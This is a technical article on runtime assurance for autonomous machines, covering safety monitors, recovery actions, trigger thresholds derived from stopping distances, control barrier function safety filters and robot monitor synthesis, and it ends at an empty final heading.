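# Runtime assurance for autonomous systems: rejecting commands, forcing a safe state and returning control to an operator

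## What a safety monitor does after it finds an error

Runtime assurance is a method for keeping a machine safe when nobody can fully verify the component that controls it. That component, the primary controller, may be a neural network, a commercial autopilot whose source code the buyer has never seen, or a person. A second, much simpler component, the safety monitor, checks the machine's behaviour or the primary controller's commands as the machine runs, and intervenes when they come too close to a limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) lists applications to aircraft, road vehicles, walking robots, robot arms and spacecraft. In aviation the method has its own standard, ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which engineers usually cite as F3269.

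After a safety monitor detects an error, it must trigger a recovery action, because detection alone does not change the machine's course. The monitor can stop or alter the command, force the machine into a state where it can safely remain, or give control to a human operator.

### Why engineers bound a controller instead of certifying it

Before an aircraft flies, aviation authorities ordinarily want the developer to show that a sufficiently rigorous process produced each piece of hardware and software. ASTM calls this design-time assurance. For software, it means written requirements, a trace from each requirement to the code, tests that cover the code, and grounds for believing that the code does nothing beyond the requirements. In 2017, ASTM's committee listed these items as difficult to provide for complex functions. The list appears in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely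 Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), a marked-up comparison of the first and second editions. A neural network fits this scheme badly because its behaviour comes from training data, and no part of it corresponds to a requirement such as "stay 50 metres above the ground".

Testing cannot easily show that a failure is "extremely improbable", which in commercial aviation means a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, as Hobbs and colleagues note. One aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours.

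A designer can leave the complicated component unverified and verify something simpler that limits the damage it can do. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains this with a sorting program. Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting routine too intricate to verify and a slow one, bubble sort, that has been proved correct. The fast routine runs first, inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. When it finishes, a single pass through the list checks whether the items are in order. If they are not, or if the routine overruns a timer, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, even if the fast routine is faulty, and the sorting is usually fast.

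Control is harder than sorting because there is often no way to tell whether a steering command is right, though it may be possible to predict where it would lead. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might take the system outside the region where the simple controller can keep it stable, and to accept all others. His example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The aircraft should stay within the secondary controller's stability envelope while the normal controller is in use.

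According to Hobbs and colleagues, checking the protection does not get harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and the check does not have to be repeated when that controller changes. But the guarantee depends on how accurately the machine is modeled, and it no longer holds if the real machine departs far from the model. ASTM advises designers not to use runtime assurance as a substitute for good design, and in the 2017 edition it treated repeated recoveries in a single mission as a possible sign that the primary controller was not working properly.

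A developer who adds a safety monitor still has to persuade someone that the system is safe enough, and does so with a safety case. ASEMS's *Safety Case*, part of the UK Ministry of Defence's safety guidance, defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. The document that people pass around is strictly a safety case report, a summary of the arguments, as ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) explains. With a monitor, the developer has to show that whenever the primary controller makes a dangerous error, the monitor will react in time and the recovery action will keep the system within its limits, rather than that the controller never makes such an error.

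### The path of one command

F3269 names five parts. The complex function is the primary controller. The other four are an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions, here called recovery controllers. These four must be "assured", meaning that there is sufficient evidence of the rigour behind them. In a drone, for example, the complex function might be a neural network that has just commanded a descent towards a hillside.

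1. Sensor readings arrive at the input manager, which prepares trustworthy data for the monitor and the recovery controller. It discards or flags impossible values, such as a compass heading above 360 degrees. It also compares independent measurements with each other: if the altimeter shows a steep fall while the vertical speed is zero, one of them is wrong.
2. The neural network's command goes to the switch. If the monitor inspects commands directly, a copy also goes through the input manager.
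3. The monitor compares the command, or the drone's actual behaviour, with a trigger threshold, a limit set inside the true safety boundary to leave room for a reaction.
4. If the descent stays within the threshold, the network remains in charge. If it does not, the monitor selects a recovery controller, here a plain climb to a safe height, and sends that selection to the switch.
5. The switch takes its selection only from the monitor and passes on the output of exactly one source at any time. The recovery controller must have its output ready at the moment of selection.
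6. Once the drone is clear of the hill and the network's commands are acceptable again, the monitor may give control back.

The detour in the second step was added late. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped to write the standard's second edition, shows a draft in which the command ran straight from the complex function to the monitor. The paper reports that the working group was still debating whether to reroute the command, out of concern that unchecked data might corrupt the monitor, the one component that has to stay trustworthy. The published standard sends the command through the input manager, which checks it but preserves its behaviour.

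The choice in the third step affects recovery. A monitor that observes only the drone's behaviour requires no information about the network, so it suits a closed commercial product. However, it can react only after a bad command has begun to take effect, when it is too late to reject that command.

### From factory upgrades to an aviation standard

The idea began in factory control software, not in aircraft or machine learning. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) was written to help factories whose managers were afraid to update their software. In one of its anecdotes, a research department finds a way to improve a plant's yield, but the line manager refuses to install it because the last change to the control code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

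Engineers usually protected these systems by running copies of the software on several computers and taking the majority output, but this did not make upgrades easier. If they upgraded one computer in three, the other two outvoted it, but if they upgraded two and the new version had a bug, the whole system failed. Sha and colleagues proposed the Simplex architecture, in which new software can run the plant while a trusted safety controller stands by to take over. They demonstrated it on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller balances it, and invited the audience to put bugs into the control software while it ran.

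Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the Simplex architecture to a process for making semiconductors. The title of Sha's 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", became the principle's slogan. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes the design as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory applied the name "run time assurance" to the same framework in 2013, and ASTM's committee on unmanned aircraft turned it into the first edition of the F3269 standard in 2017.

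The second edition of the ASTM standard, approved in July 2021, dropped "flight" and "unmanned" from the title. It can also apply to crewed aircraft and ground systems, and it allows a human to serve as either the complex function or a recovery function. Its main text omits a useful distinction from the 2017 edition between temporary recoveries, after which the primary controller resumes, and terminal recoveries, which last until the flight ends. ASTM still lists the 2021 edition as active, and GlobalSpec, a catalogue of engineering standards, shows no later edition.

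### Detecting an error and recovering from it

Hobbs and colleagues describe a student F-16 pilot who lost consciousness over Arizona in May 2016, during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet rolled into a dive and fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed the student to recover as the jet passed 12,500 feet, then twice more. A cockpit warning also sounded "altitude, altitude" at about 11,000 feet. The unconscious student could not respond to any of these warnings. At about the time of the instructor's third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the Air Force had begun to field less than two years earlier, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

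The instructor and the cockpit warning had both detected the danger early enough for a conscious pilot to act, but only the automatic system could recover the aircraft without the pilot.

ASTM also separates detection from recovery when it describes what can happen after a system crosses the trigger threshold. In the best case, the recovery controller brings the system back inside the threshold and the primary controller resumes. In other cases, the recovery controller stays in charge, either because it can keep the system within its safety limits but cannot return it to normal operation, or because the primary controller keeps issuing unacceptable commands. In the worst case, the monitor triggers as designed but the recovery controller cannot keep the system within its limits. ASTM counts this as a failure of the whole runtime assurance system. For the same reason, the standard's definition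 of coverage includes only conditions where both a working monitor and a working recovery exist. The number of errors a monitor catches is therefore not enough to show that a system is safe.

### Three families of recovery action

The mildest intervention rejects or corrects a single command and leaves the primary controller in charge. Sha's infusion pump illustrates command rejection. After surgery, a patient presses a button for more morphine, and the designer cannot verify that patient's behavior. Such pumps commonly enforce a lockout interval during which further presses have no effect, but the patient keeps the button and a later press may succeed. Command correction instead replaces the proposed command with a nearby safe one. In the notation of Hobbs and colleagues, the primary controller proposes $u_{\mathrm{des}}$ and the machine receives $u_{\mathrm{act}}$, which must keep the machine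 within its safety constraints while staying as close to $u_{\mathrm{des}}$ as possible. This closeness is commonly measured by $\|u_{\mathrm{act}} - u_{\mathrm{des}}\|$. The switch in F3269 is coarser because it selects between complete command sources rather than blending them.

Forcing the system into a safe state takes control away from the primary controller entirely. A safe state is a condition that the system can reach and remain in at acceptable risk, given where it is. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German Aerospace Center study in which a geofence, a boundary held in software, keeps an unmanned cargo aircraft over unpopulated land. If the aircraft crosses the boundary, the runtime assurance system ends the flight before the aircraft can reach a populated area. The cargo is not delivered, and safety depends on the aircraft coming down where nobody lives.

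The last option is to hand control to a human operator. Nagarajan and colleagues give the example of a light aircraft with an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. An automatic recovery controller provides the first protection, and the pilot provides the second by disengaging the autopilot or taking the yoke. Flight-test programmes for autonomous aircraft have long relied on a safety pilot in much the same way, to catch whatever the automatic protections miss.

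The pilot does not have a fixed role in runtime assurance. In ASTM's ground-collision example, the pilot is the unassured function, which the system must guard against because people can become disoriented or pass out. In the learning-autopilot example, a pilot is the backup. The same person can fit both descriptions at different times, so a safety case that relies on handover has to show why the pilot will be a reliable backup when needed.

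### What developers do in practice

In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025) asked developers how their systems handled violations and errors by autonomous components. Thirty-four people answered this question, and each could choose several options.

| Response to a violation or error | Reported share |
|---|---|
| Notify the human operator | 30% |
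| Hand control to the operator | 20% |
| Autonomous action | 16% |
| Autonomous response and adaptation of the mission | 14% |
| Treat it like a system failure | 14% |
| Take control away from the operator | 3% |

These figures are almost certainly percentages of all the boxes ticked, although Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues describe them as percentages of respondents. Thirty per cent of the 34 respondents would be 10.2 people. The listed shares also add up to 97%, with write-in answers accounting for the rest, which would be a strange coincidence if these were shares of respondents who had each ticked several boxes. A total of 70 ticks reproduces every figure, with 21 for notification, 14 for handover and 2 for taking control away, though a few nearby totals would fit too. If there were 70 ticks, about three in five respondents used notification and about two in five used handover, about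 twice the shares that the paper reports.

Notification was thus the most common response. It does not recover the system by itself, because the primary controller stays in charge until a person reads the message and acts. Taking control away from the human, which saved the F-16 pilot, was the rarest response. The questionnaire had no separate option for rejecting or correcting commands, so the results do not show how often developers use that response. Such cases may have been counted under "autonomous action".

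The sample is small, and the researchers recruited it through their own contacts, mailing lists and conferences. The answers date from April to June 2019, before learned controllers became widespread. Only 12% of the autonomous components in the survey used machine learning, and rule-based methods were the most common. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues are repeating the survey.

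## How early the monitor must act

Notifying an operator, handing over control and braking automatically all take time, and the vehicle keeps moving in the meantime. For each recovery action, the designer has to find the last moment at which it can start and still have room to finish, and set the trigger threshold before that.

### Limits not yet broken and limits that can still be kept

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between states in which a machine has not yet broken a safety limit and states from which it can still avoid breaking one. A state means everything that determines how the machine will move next, typically its position and velocity. Each safety limit becomes a function $\varphi_i(x)$ of the state $x$ that turns negative when the machine breaks the limit. The constraint set holds all the states that currently respect every limit:

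$$C_A = \{x : \varphi_i(x) \ge 0 \text{ for every } i\}$$

The safe set, $C_S$, is usually smaller than the constraint set, $C_A$. It contains the states from which some available control can keep the machine inside $C_A$ from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is not in the safe set. Braking at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, it would need about 125 metres to stop, so it is in an inevitable collision state.

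A monitor that checks only the constraint set would not react to this car until impact. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) raises the same problem for monitors generated automatically from written rules. By the time such a monitor detects that a physical system is about to break a rule, the system may already be in a region where no action can satisfy the rule.

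In control theory, the viability kernel is the set of all states from which some control can keep the machine within its constraints indefinitely. The monitor's safe set is usually smaller, because it includes only the states from which the installed recovery controller can do this. A drone whose recovery controller can only brake has a smaller safe set than an identical drone whose controller can also climb over the obstacle. So if a developer replaces the recovery controller, the old trigger threshold may no longer be valid.

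### The highest safe speed at each distance

For a vehicle heading straight for a wall, school mechanics gives the boundary of the safe set. Let the vehicle be at distance $d$, moving at speed $v$, with maximum braking $a$. Under full braking it stops after $v/a$ seconds. Its average speed during that time is $v/2$, so it covers $v^2/2a$. This distance must not exceed $d$, which gives the highest safe speed:

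$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{2ad}$$

Hobbs and colleagues derive the same curve with the braking set to 1. The quantity $h = 2ad - v^2$ shows why the curve is a true boundary. It is positive below the curve and negative above it. While the vehicle brakes fully, $d$ falls at the rate $v$ and $v$ falls at the rate $a$, so $h$ changes at the rate $-2av + 2av = 0$. A vehicle on the curve therefore stays on it and stops just as it reaches the wall. Weaker braking makes $h$ fall, so $h$ cannot rise while the vehicle is approaching the wall, and a collision is certain once $h$ is negative.

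Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance. A drone that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 4.5 m to stop from 6 m/s and 18 m from 12 m/s.

### Where the time goes

The formula assumes that braking begins at once. In practice the system first has to sense its position, decide to intervene, and switch to a recovery controller whose commands then have to take hold. If these delays add up to $t$, the distance required is

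$$d_{\text{req}} = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Suppose a drone flies towards a boundary at 12 m/s, can brake at 4 m/s² and has 0.5 s of latency. The breakdown of this latency below is only illustrative.

| Stage | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 0.2 s | 2.4 m |
| Deciding | 0.1 s | 1.2 m |
| Switching, until the brakes take hold | 0.2 s | 2.4 m |
| Braking manoeuvre | 3.0 s | 18 m |
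| Total | 3.5 s | 24 m |

A half-second delay between a hazard appearing and the vehicle responding is realistic. PX4's *Collision Prevention*, a manual page for an open-source drone autopilot, gives a sensor delay of practically zero for a rangefinder wired to the flight controller and up to 0.2 s for an external camera system. The drone's actual speed then lags behind the commanded speed, typically by 0.1 to 0.5 s. The safety calculation itself can be quick. In *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions* (Abate, Mote and colleagues, 2022), each check took about a millisecond on a test platform that updated its controls ten times a second. On such a system, a hazard that appears just after one update can go without a response for almost 100 milliseconds, far longer than the calculation takes.

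The 24 m also depends on the drone's speed staying constant during the half second of latency, and a faulty primary controller may not keep it constant. If the controller accelerates the drone towards the boundary at 4 m/s² until braking begins, the drone covers 6.5 m instead of 6 m and reaches 14 m/s. It then needs another 24.5 m to stop, or 31 m in all.

If the drone has to detect an obstacle with its own sensor, the same equation limits its speed. PX4 includes the sensor's range in its speed limit and by default forbids movement in any direction where it has no data. With the braking and latency from the example, a drone with a 10 m sensor range could fly no faster than about 7 m/s.

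### Why each recovery action needs its own threshold

Automatic braking must begin its half-second sequence while the drone is at least 24 m from the boundary. If a person first needs 5 s to respond, the drone flies another 60 m, so the threshold increases to 84 m. The 5 s is an assumption, and measured response times vary widely with what the person was doing beforehand. The calculation also assumes that the person brakes as hard as the automation would.

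A handover at 30 m would therefore come too late, even though automatic braking would still work. If the hazard is an unexpected obstacle and the sensors reach only 40 m, no threshold allows a 5 s handover at this speed. At 6 m/s the same handover needs only 37.5 m, so a designer who wants a person to take over can have the system slow down before it requests the handover.

The threshold for rejecting a command depends on the command. Suppose any command the monitor lets through acts for the full half second before braking can replace it. At 28 m from the boundary, the monitor can accept a command to hold 12 m/s, because the drone can still stop in 24 m. It should reject a command to accelerate at 4 m/s², because the drone would then need 31 m to stop.

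But rejecting the command does not slow the drone. If the previous command stays in force, the drone reaches the 24 m line a third of a second later, at which point it must brake. Rejection alone is enough when the system can safely continue as it is, as with Sha's infusion pump, where ignoring a button press makes nothing worse. A vehicle closing on a boundary also needs a stopping action with its own threshold.

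### The fault-tolerant time interval

Car makers express the same problem in terms of time. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles' electrical and electronic systems, uses the fault-tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the definition from the standard's 2018 edition as the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event. Texas Instruments, in a safety manual for its chips, likens this interval to the "process safety time" in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics.

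The system must handle the fault within this interval. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) describes the handling time as the time to detect the fault plus the time to react and enter a safe state. If a function is spread over many components, each adds its own delay. A central computer reduces the delay but creates a single point of failure. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) analyses a car with a normal and a fallback driving channel, and requires every step of the switch between them to fit within the interval.

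A moving vehicle needs room to brake, so its monitor must act before the fault-tolerant time interval ends. Suppose the drone's primary controller fails 60 m from the boundary and the drone flies on at 12 m/s. It would cross the boundary after 5 s, which is the fault-tolerant time interval. Braking must take effect while the drone is still 18 m from the boundary, so sensing, deciding and switching must be complete within 3.5 s of the fault.

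If the reaction ends when the drone has stopped, subtracting the 3 s of braking from the 5 s interval leaves only 2 s for everything else. That limit is safe but stricter than necessary, because the drone would cover its braking distance in 1.5 s if it did not slow down. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020), which adapts the ISO scheme to networked devices, defines the reaction as ending when the system reaches a "controlled state". A designer who took that to mean the moment the brakes take hold could let the drone use the whole 5 s, start braking at the boundary and overshoot it by 18 m. A safety case that quotes a fault-tolerant time interval for a moving vehicle should therefore also state when the manoeuvre has to start, and derive that moment from the vehicle's motion. *Leveraging Risk Tolerances and Simple Kinematics to Quantify Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2021) takes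 a similar approach for commercial trucks.

The standard calls for developers to identify the interval and divide it up, but offers very little guidance on how, according to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019). Jones and colleagues point out that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs but judge subjectively when the hazardous event begins. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, calculated from quantities such as proximity, relative speed and visibility. For each hazard, they measure the time from the injected fault until the score passes a chosen threshold, and take the shortest result as the interval. This makes the measurement repeatable, though someone still has to choose the threshold.

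The interval is a minimum, so the worst situation determines it. If a fault occurred when the drone was 10 m from the boundary and flying toward it at 12 m/s, the drone would have 0.8 s before crossing and could not stop in time even if it braked at once. A monitor that watches position and speed would prevent this case by keeping the drone from flying that fast so close to the boundary.

### Safe regions computed in advance and recoveries simulated in operation

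The monitor must be able to tell whether the current state is inside the safe set. One way is to compute the set before the system goes into service and store it as a formula. For the drone, the formula is $h = 2ad - v^2$ with an allowance for latency, and the monitor only has to check its sign. Hobbs and colleagues call this the explicit approach. It needs little computation at run time, and the developer can prove once, offline, that the recovery controller never lets the system leave the stored region.

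The safe region is hard to compute. For a machine with many interacting variables, the computation may be intractable, and the methods that do work often return a region much smaller than the true safe set, so the monitor intervenes in states from which the machine could still have recovered. A stored region also goes out of date if an obstacle moves or the machine picks up a heavy load.

The alternative, which Hobbs and colleagues call implicit, is to simulate the recovery during operation. At each update the monitor predicts where the proposed command would take the machine and the path the recovery controller would follow from there. It accepts the command if the whole path respects the limits and ends in a small region the developer has already shown to be safe. For a multicopter that region might be a hover with clear space around it. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so it needs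 something like a circle it can fly repeatedly. A spacecraft can use a set of safe orbits. To account for a new obstacle, the developer only has to update the simulation.

Abate and colleagues combined the two methods for a spacecraft that must keep its pointing axis within a fixed angle of a target direction. Limits on the available torque made it hard to compute a large safe region in advance, so they computed a small one and extended it by prediction. Because disturbances make the future uncertain, the monitor predicts a series of boxes, each containing every state the spacecraft could reach if the disturbing torque stays within an assumed range. It passes the command only if every box is within the angle limit and the last lies wholly inside the small region. They tested this on hardware at the Georgia Institute of Technology, where a person used a joystick to give potentially unsafe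 commands and the monitor overrode them when necessary.

Simulating a recovery can also fail to produce an acceptable path. Abate, Feron and Coogan therefore require the primary controller to provide a checked route back to the verified region before it may leave. The monitor stores the latest route. If the primary controller later fails to produce a new one, the system follows the stored route back, and the recovery controller keeps control from then on.

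For a simple system, it makes little difference whether the monitor uses a stored safe region or simulates the recovery. Hobbs and colleagues simulated both approaches on the vehicle-and-wall problem, and the monitors allowed almost the same range of movement. For a complex system, simulating the recovery is often the only practical option. The safety case for a stored region needs a proof that the region is safe and that the model behind it still fits the machine. For a simulated recovery, it also needs evidence that the simulation always finishes on time. The spacecraft design assumes that its computing time is negligible, which was reasonable at a hundredth of the update period but would not be on a much slower computer. The simulation also checks only sampled moments. At ten samples a second, a drone flying at 12 m/s moves 1.2 m between checks, far enough to hit a thin obstacle that neither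 sample touches.

### What sensor error, wind and model error add

The 24 m figure is for a drone that knows its position and speed exactly and brakes exactly as modelled. The table shows how the required distance grows with some plausible errors.

| Error | Distance required | Added to 24 m |
|---|---|---|
| Position wrong by 2 m | 26 m | 2 m |
| True speed 12.5 m/s, not 12 | 25.8 m | 1.8 m |
| Latency 0.7 s, not 0.5 | 26.4 m | 2.4 m |
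| Wind cuts braking from 4 to 3 m/s² | 30 m | 6 m |
| All four together | 36.8 m | 12.8 m |

A position error adds only its own length to the distance the monitor must allow for stopping, but an error in estimated braking adds a distance that grows with the square of the speed. A worn motor or an unexpectedly heavy payload would weaken braking, as the wind does, so it makes sense to measure braking under bad conditions before paying for a better position sensor.

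German drone rules use a similar sum. The *Volume planner instructions* from dipul, the German government's drone platform, explain that applicants for some flight authorisations must define a contingency volume around the planned flight area. Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator*, which follows a guide from the German aviation authority, adds five distances to get the volume's width. Three are fixed allowances, apparently for satellite positioning, position holding and map error. The fourth is speed multiplied by reaction time, and the fifth is the stopping distance, with the braking calculated from the drone's maximum tilt. A tilt of about 22 degrees corresponds to braking at 4 m/s², so the last two terms match the example's 6 m and 18 m.

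Adding worst cases guarantees safety only while every error stays within its assumed bound. A gust stronger than the designer allowed for can still carry the drone across the boundary. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend that the monitor use a region slightly smaller than the safe set, and that the recovery controller steer the machine back into that region if something pushes it out. If the monitor simulates recoveries, the error bounds must also widen the further ahead it predicts, because small errors in the starting state grow along the path.

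If a sensor stops working altogether, PX4 commands the drone to stop only after more than half a second without range data. At 12 m/s, the drone covers 6 m in half a second. The manual also warns that the distance setting is measured from the sensor, so the propellers may be closer to the wall than the set distance. If the operator sets the delay allowance too high, the drone may slow down, speed up and slow down again as it approaches an obstacle.

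## Rejecting or correcting a command

Suppose again that the drone is 28 m from its boundary, flying towards it at 12 m/s, when the primary controller commands an acceleration of 4 m/s². The monitor can block the command and leave the drone following its previous one. It can limit the acceleration to a fixed maximum, say 1 m/s², wherever the drone is. Or it can calculate which accelerations are safe at this distance and speed, and pass on the one nearest to 4 m/s².

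Blocking a command requires only a yes-or-no check, and limiting it to a fixed range is even simpler. Hobbs and colleagues call this clamping and write it as $\max(-1, \min(1, u))$ for a command $u$ that must stay between −1 and 1. Clamping keeps commands within what the motors can deliver or the airframe can bear, but it doesn't account for the machine's position. A limit of 1 m/s² is needlessly strict when the drone is 500 m from the boundary and far too loose at 10 m. To find the nearest safe command, the monitor also needs a model of how the machine will move.

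### Finding the nearest safe command

Control engineers call a component that corrects commands in this way a "safety filter". At each update the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

$$u_{\mathrm{act}} = \arg\min_{u \in U} \|u - u_{\mathrm{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0$$

Here $U$ is the set of commands that the actuators can carry out, and $h$ is a function that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside it. Its rate of change, $\dot h$, depends on the command. The function $\alpha$ increases with $h$ and is zero when $h$ is zero. The simplest choice is $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$ for some positive number $\gamma$. With this choice, the constraint, called the barrier condition, lets $h$ fall no faster than $\gamma h$ per second. Almost any command is therefore acceptable deep inside the safe set, where $h$ is large,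 but $h$ must not fall at all on the boundary.

For a vehicle approaching a wall, the earlier formula $h = 2ad - v^2$ will serve, with $a$ the maximum braking, $d$ the distance and $v$ the speed. Let $u$ be the commanded acceleration towards the wall. Distance falls at the rate $v$ and speed changes at the rate $u$, so

$$\dot h = -2av - 2vu = -2v(a + u)$$

Putting this into the barrier condition and solving for $u$ gives an upper limit on the acceleration:

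$$u \le -a + \frac{\gamma\,(2ad - v^2)}{2v}$$

The filter passes the request if it is below this limit and otherwise sends the limit, so it needs no optimisation software. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the equivalent closed-form solution for any system with a single barrier condition. The drone is flying at 12 m/s and can brake or accelerate at up to 4 m/s². Its largest permitted acceleration depends on the distance and on $\gamma$ as follows.

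| Distance to boundary | Limit with γ = 1 per second | Limit with γ = 4 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 42 m | +4 m/s² (no restriction) | +4 m/s² (no restriction) |
| 30 m | 0 | +4 m/s² (no restriction) |
| 24 m | −2 m/s² | +4 m/s² (no restriction) |
| 21 m | −3 m/s² | 0 |
| 18 m | −4 m/s² (full braking) | −4 m/s² (full braking) |

Both filters brake fully at 18 m, the drone's stopping distance. With the smaller $\gamma$, the filter starts to restrict the controller 24 m earlier and tightens gradually. With the larger $\gamma$, it starts later and goes from no restriction to full braking within 6 m. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, note that another common family of filters typically intervenes only at the edge of the safe set. They propose a version for industrial use in which one parameter sets how aggressively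 the filter intervenes.

These figures leave out latency. To allow for half a second of it at 12 m/s, the designer can move the boundary 6 m closer in the calculation. Full braking then begins at 24 m, as in the earlier example. With that allowance and $\gamma = 4$, the request for 4 m/s² at 28 m is reduced to about 1.3 m/s².

The choice of $h$ matters more than the choice of $\gamma$. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the simple form of the barrier condition works only if the command affects $\dot h$ directly, and that other constraints need an extended version of the method. The obvious choice, $h = d$, is positive until the drone reaches the boundary, but its derivative, $\dot h = -v$, does not contain the command, so the filter has nothing to adjust.

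The optimisation can also have no solution. The single drone always has one inside its safe set, because full braking makes $\dot h$ zero, which meets the condition. A solution is harder to guarantee when there are several constraints. For example, a car may have to keep its distance from the vehicles in front and behind, and no acceleration it can produce may satisfy both constraints. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes this conflict between safety and actuator limits and gives tests for linear systems that a designer can run in advance to find where a solution exists.

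A filter with a stored safe region can work without a recovery controller. Hobbs and colleagues count this as an advantage, but still advise having a recovery controller in case the filter finds no answer. The robot filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), for example, runs a fixed number of search steps to find a safe action close to the requested one, and uses a learned fallback if it finds none.

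Filtering is smoother than switching to a recovery controller. Near the threshold, a switch can flip rapidly between full acceleration and full braking, which wears out actuators and is unpleasant for passengers. In simulations by Hobbs and colleagues of a vehicle approaching a wall, the filters intervened gradually but kept the vehicle slightly further inside the safe set than the switches did. Filters also require more computation and a model the designer can differentiate.

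### Preventing a change and causing one

A safety filter suits quantities that vary continuously, such as acceleration. Many dangerous commands are discrete, such as unfolding an arm or opening a gripper, so a filter can't replace them with a slightly safer version. *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems Using Model-Checking* (Machin, Dufossé et al., 2014) presents a method for choosing a monitor's response to such commands.

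One classification divides interventions into inhibitions and actions. An inhibition prevents a change of state, as when the monitor rejects a command or locks the wheels of a stationary robot. An action causes a change of state, as when the monitor applies the emergency brake. Each intervention has a precondition. Locking the wheels, for example, is valid only if the robot is already standing still.

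Their main example is a factory robot with a wheeled base and an arm. The base avoids collisions using a sensor that measures its distance from obstacles, so an arm that sticks out beyond the base could hit a person who is at a safe distance from the base itself. The arm must not extend beyond the base when the robot is moving at speed $V_0$ or faster. The monitor can brake the robot and stop the arm from extending. To give the monitor time to react, the designers set a margin $m$ below $V_0$. This divides the robot's speed into three bands, and the arm has two possible positions.

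| Speed | Arm above the base | Arm extended |
|---|---|---|
| Below $V_0 - m$ | No intervention | No intervention |
| From $V_0 - m$ up to $V_0$ | Monitor keeps the arm from extending | Monitor brakes |
| $V_0$ or faster | Monitor keeps the arm from extending | Forbidden |

The middle band needs an inhibition because the robot could cross $V_0$ just as the arm moves out. If the arm is already out, blocking arm movements has no effect, so the monitor has to brake.

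The robot can no longer travel steadily in the middle band with its arm extended. It can enter that state by speeding up with the arm already out, but the monitor immediately slows it down again. It can therefore work with an extended arm only below $V_0 - m$, although doing so would be safe up to $V_0$. It must also slow down before it starts to reach for a shelf. Machin and colleagues consider the loss acceptable. Their software searched the possible combinations of rules and found three that met the requirements. The chosen combination left only one state in which the robot could not remain, while the other two each left two.

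Machin and colleagues describe an inhibition on acceleration but do not include it in this case study. In their model, it would remove even that loss: the robot could hold its speed with the arm out but not increase it. On a downward slope, however, a robot can speed up without a command to accelerate. The method assumes that inhibitions take effect instantly and completely, which a designer has to check for the real machine.

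Machin and colleagues define permissiveness, the term for what the monitor leaves intact, by the states that the robot can still reach. The weakest version requires that the robot can reach, at least once from its starting point, each state that does not break the rule. A stronger version requires that it can still do so from any state it has reached, which rules out a brake that never releases. The strongest version also requires that the robot can stay in each state, a requirement that usually has to be relaxed for some states.

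A second example shows how restrictive a safe rule can be. The same robot carries boxes on its base and must stay below a lower speed limit while it does, or the boxes may slide off. The monitor can detect a box but cannot control whether one is there, and it can intervene only by braking. Because a box could appear at any moment, the monitor would have to hold the robot to the lower limit even when it is empty to guarantee safety. The software found no acceptable set of rules.

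Machin and colleagues solved this by assuming that only the robot's own arm may place boxes on the base, and by letting the monitor observe and block the gripper. The software then found 32 acceptable sets of rules, but none of them covers a worker who ignores the instructions and puts a box on the robot by hand. The robot regained its speed because the designers assumed this hazard would not occur, and they have to justify that assumption separately in the safety case.

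The laboratory developed the method into a framework that, according to *SMOF*, starts from a hazard analysis and generates the monitor's rules automatically. LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* reports that the framework has been used on a manufacturing robot, an airport maintenance robot and a robot that feeds livestock. Requiring every harmless state to stay reachable proved too strict, because some of those states are useless to the robot. *Tuning permissiveness of active safety monitors for autonomous systems* therefore lets designers specify which tasks the robot must still be able to do, and finds more usable rules as a result. For instance, a robot that inspects runway lights has to get very close to them, so a monitor that kept it well clear of every object would prevent the inspection.

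### What a monitor can enforce in theory

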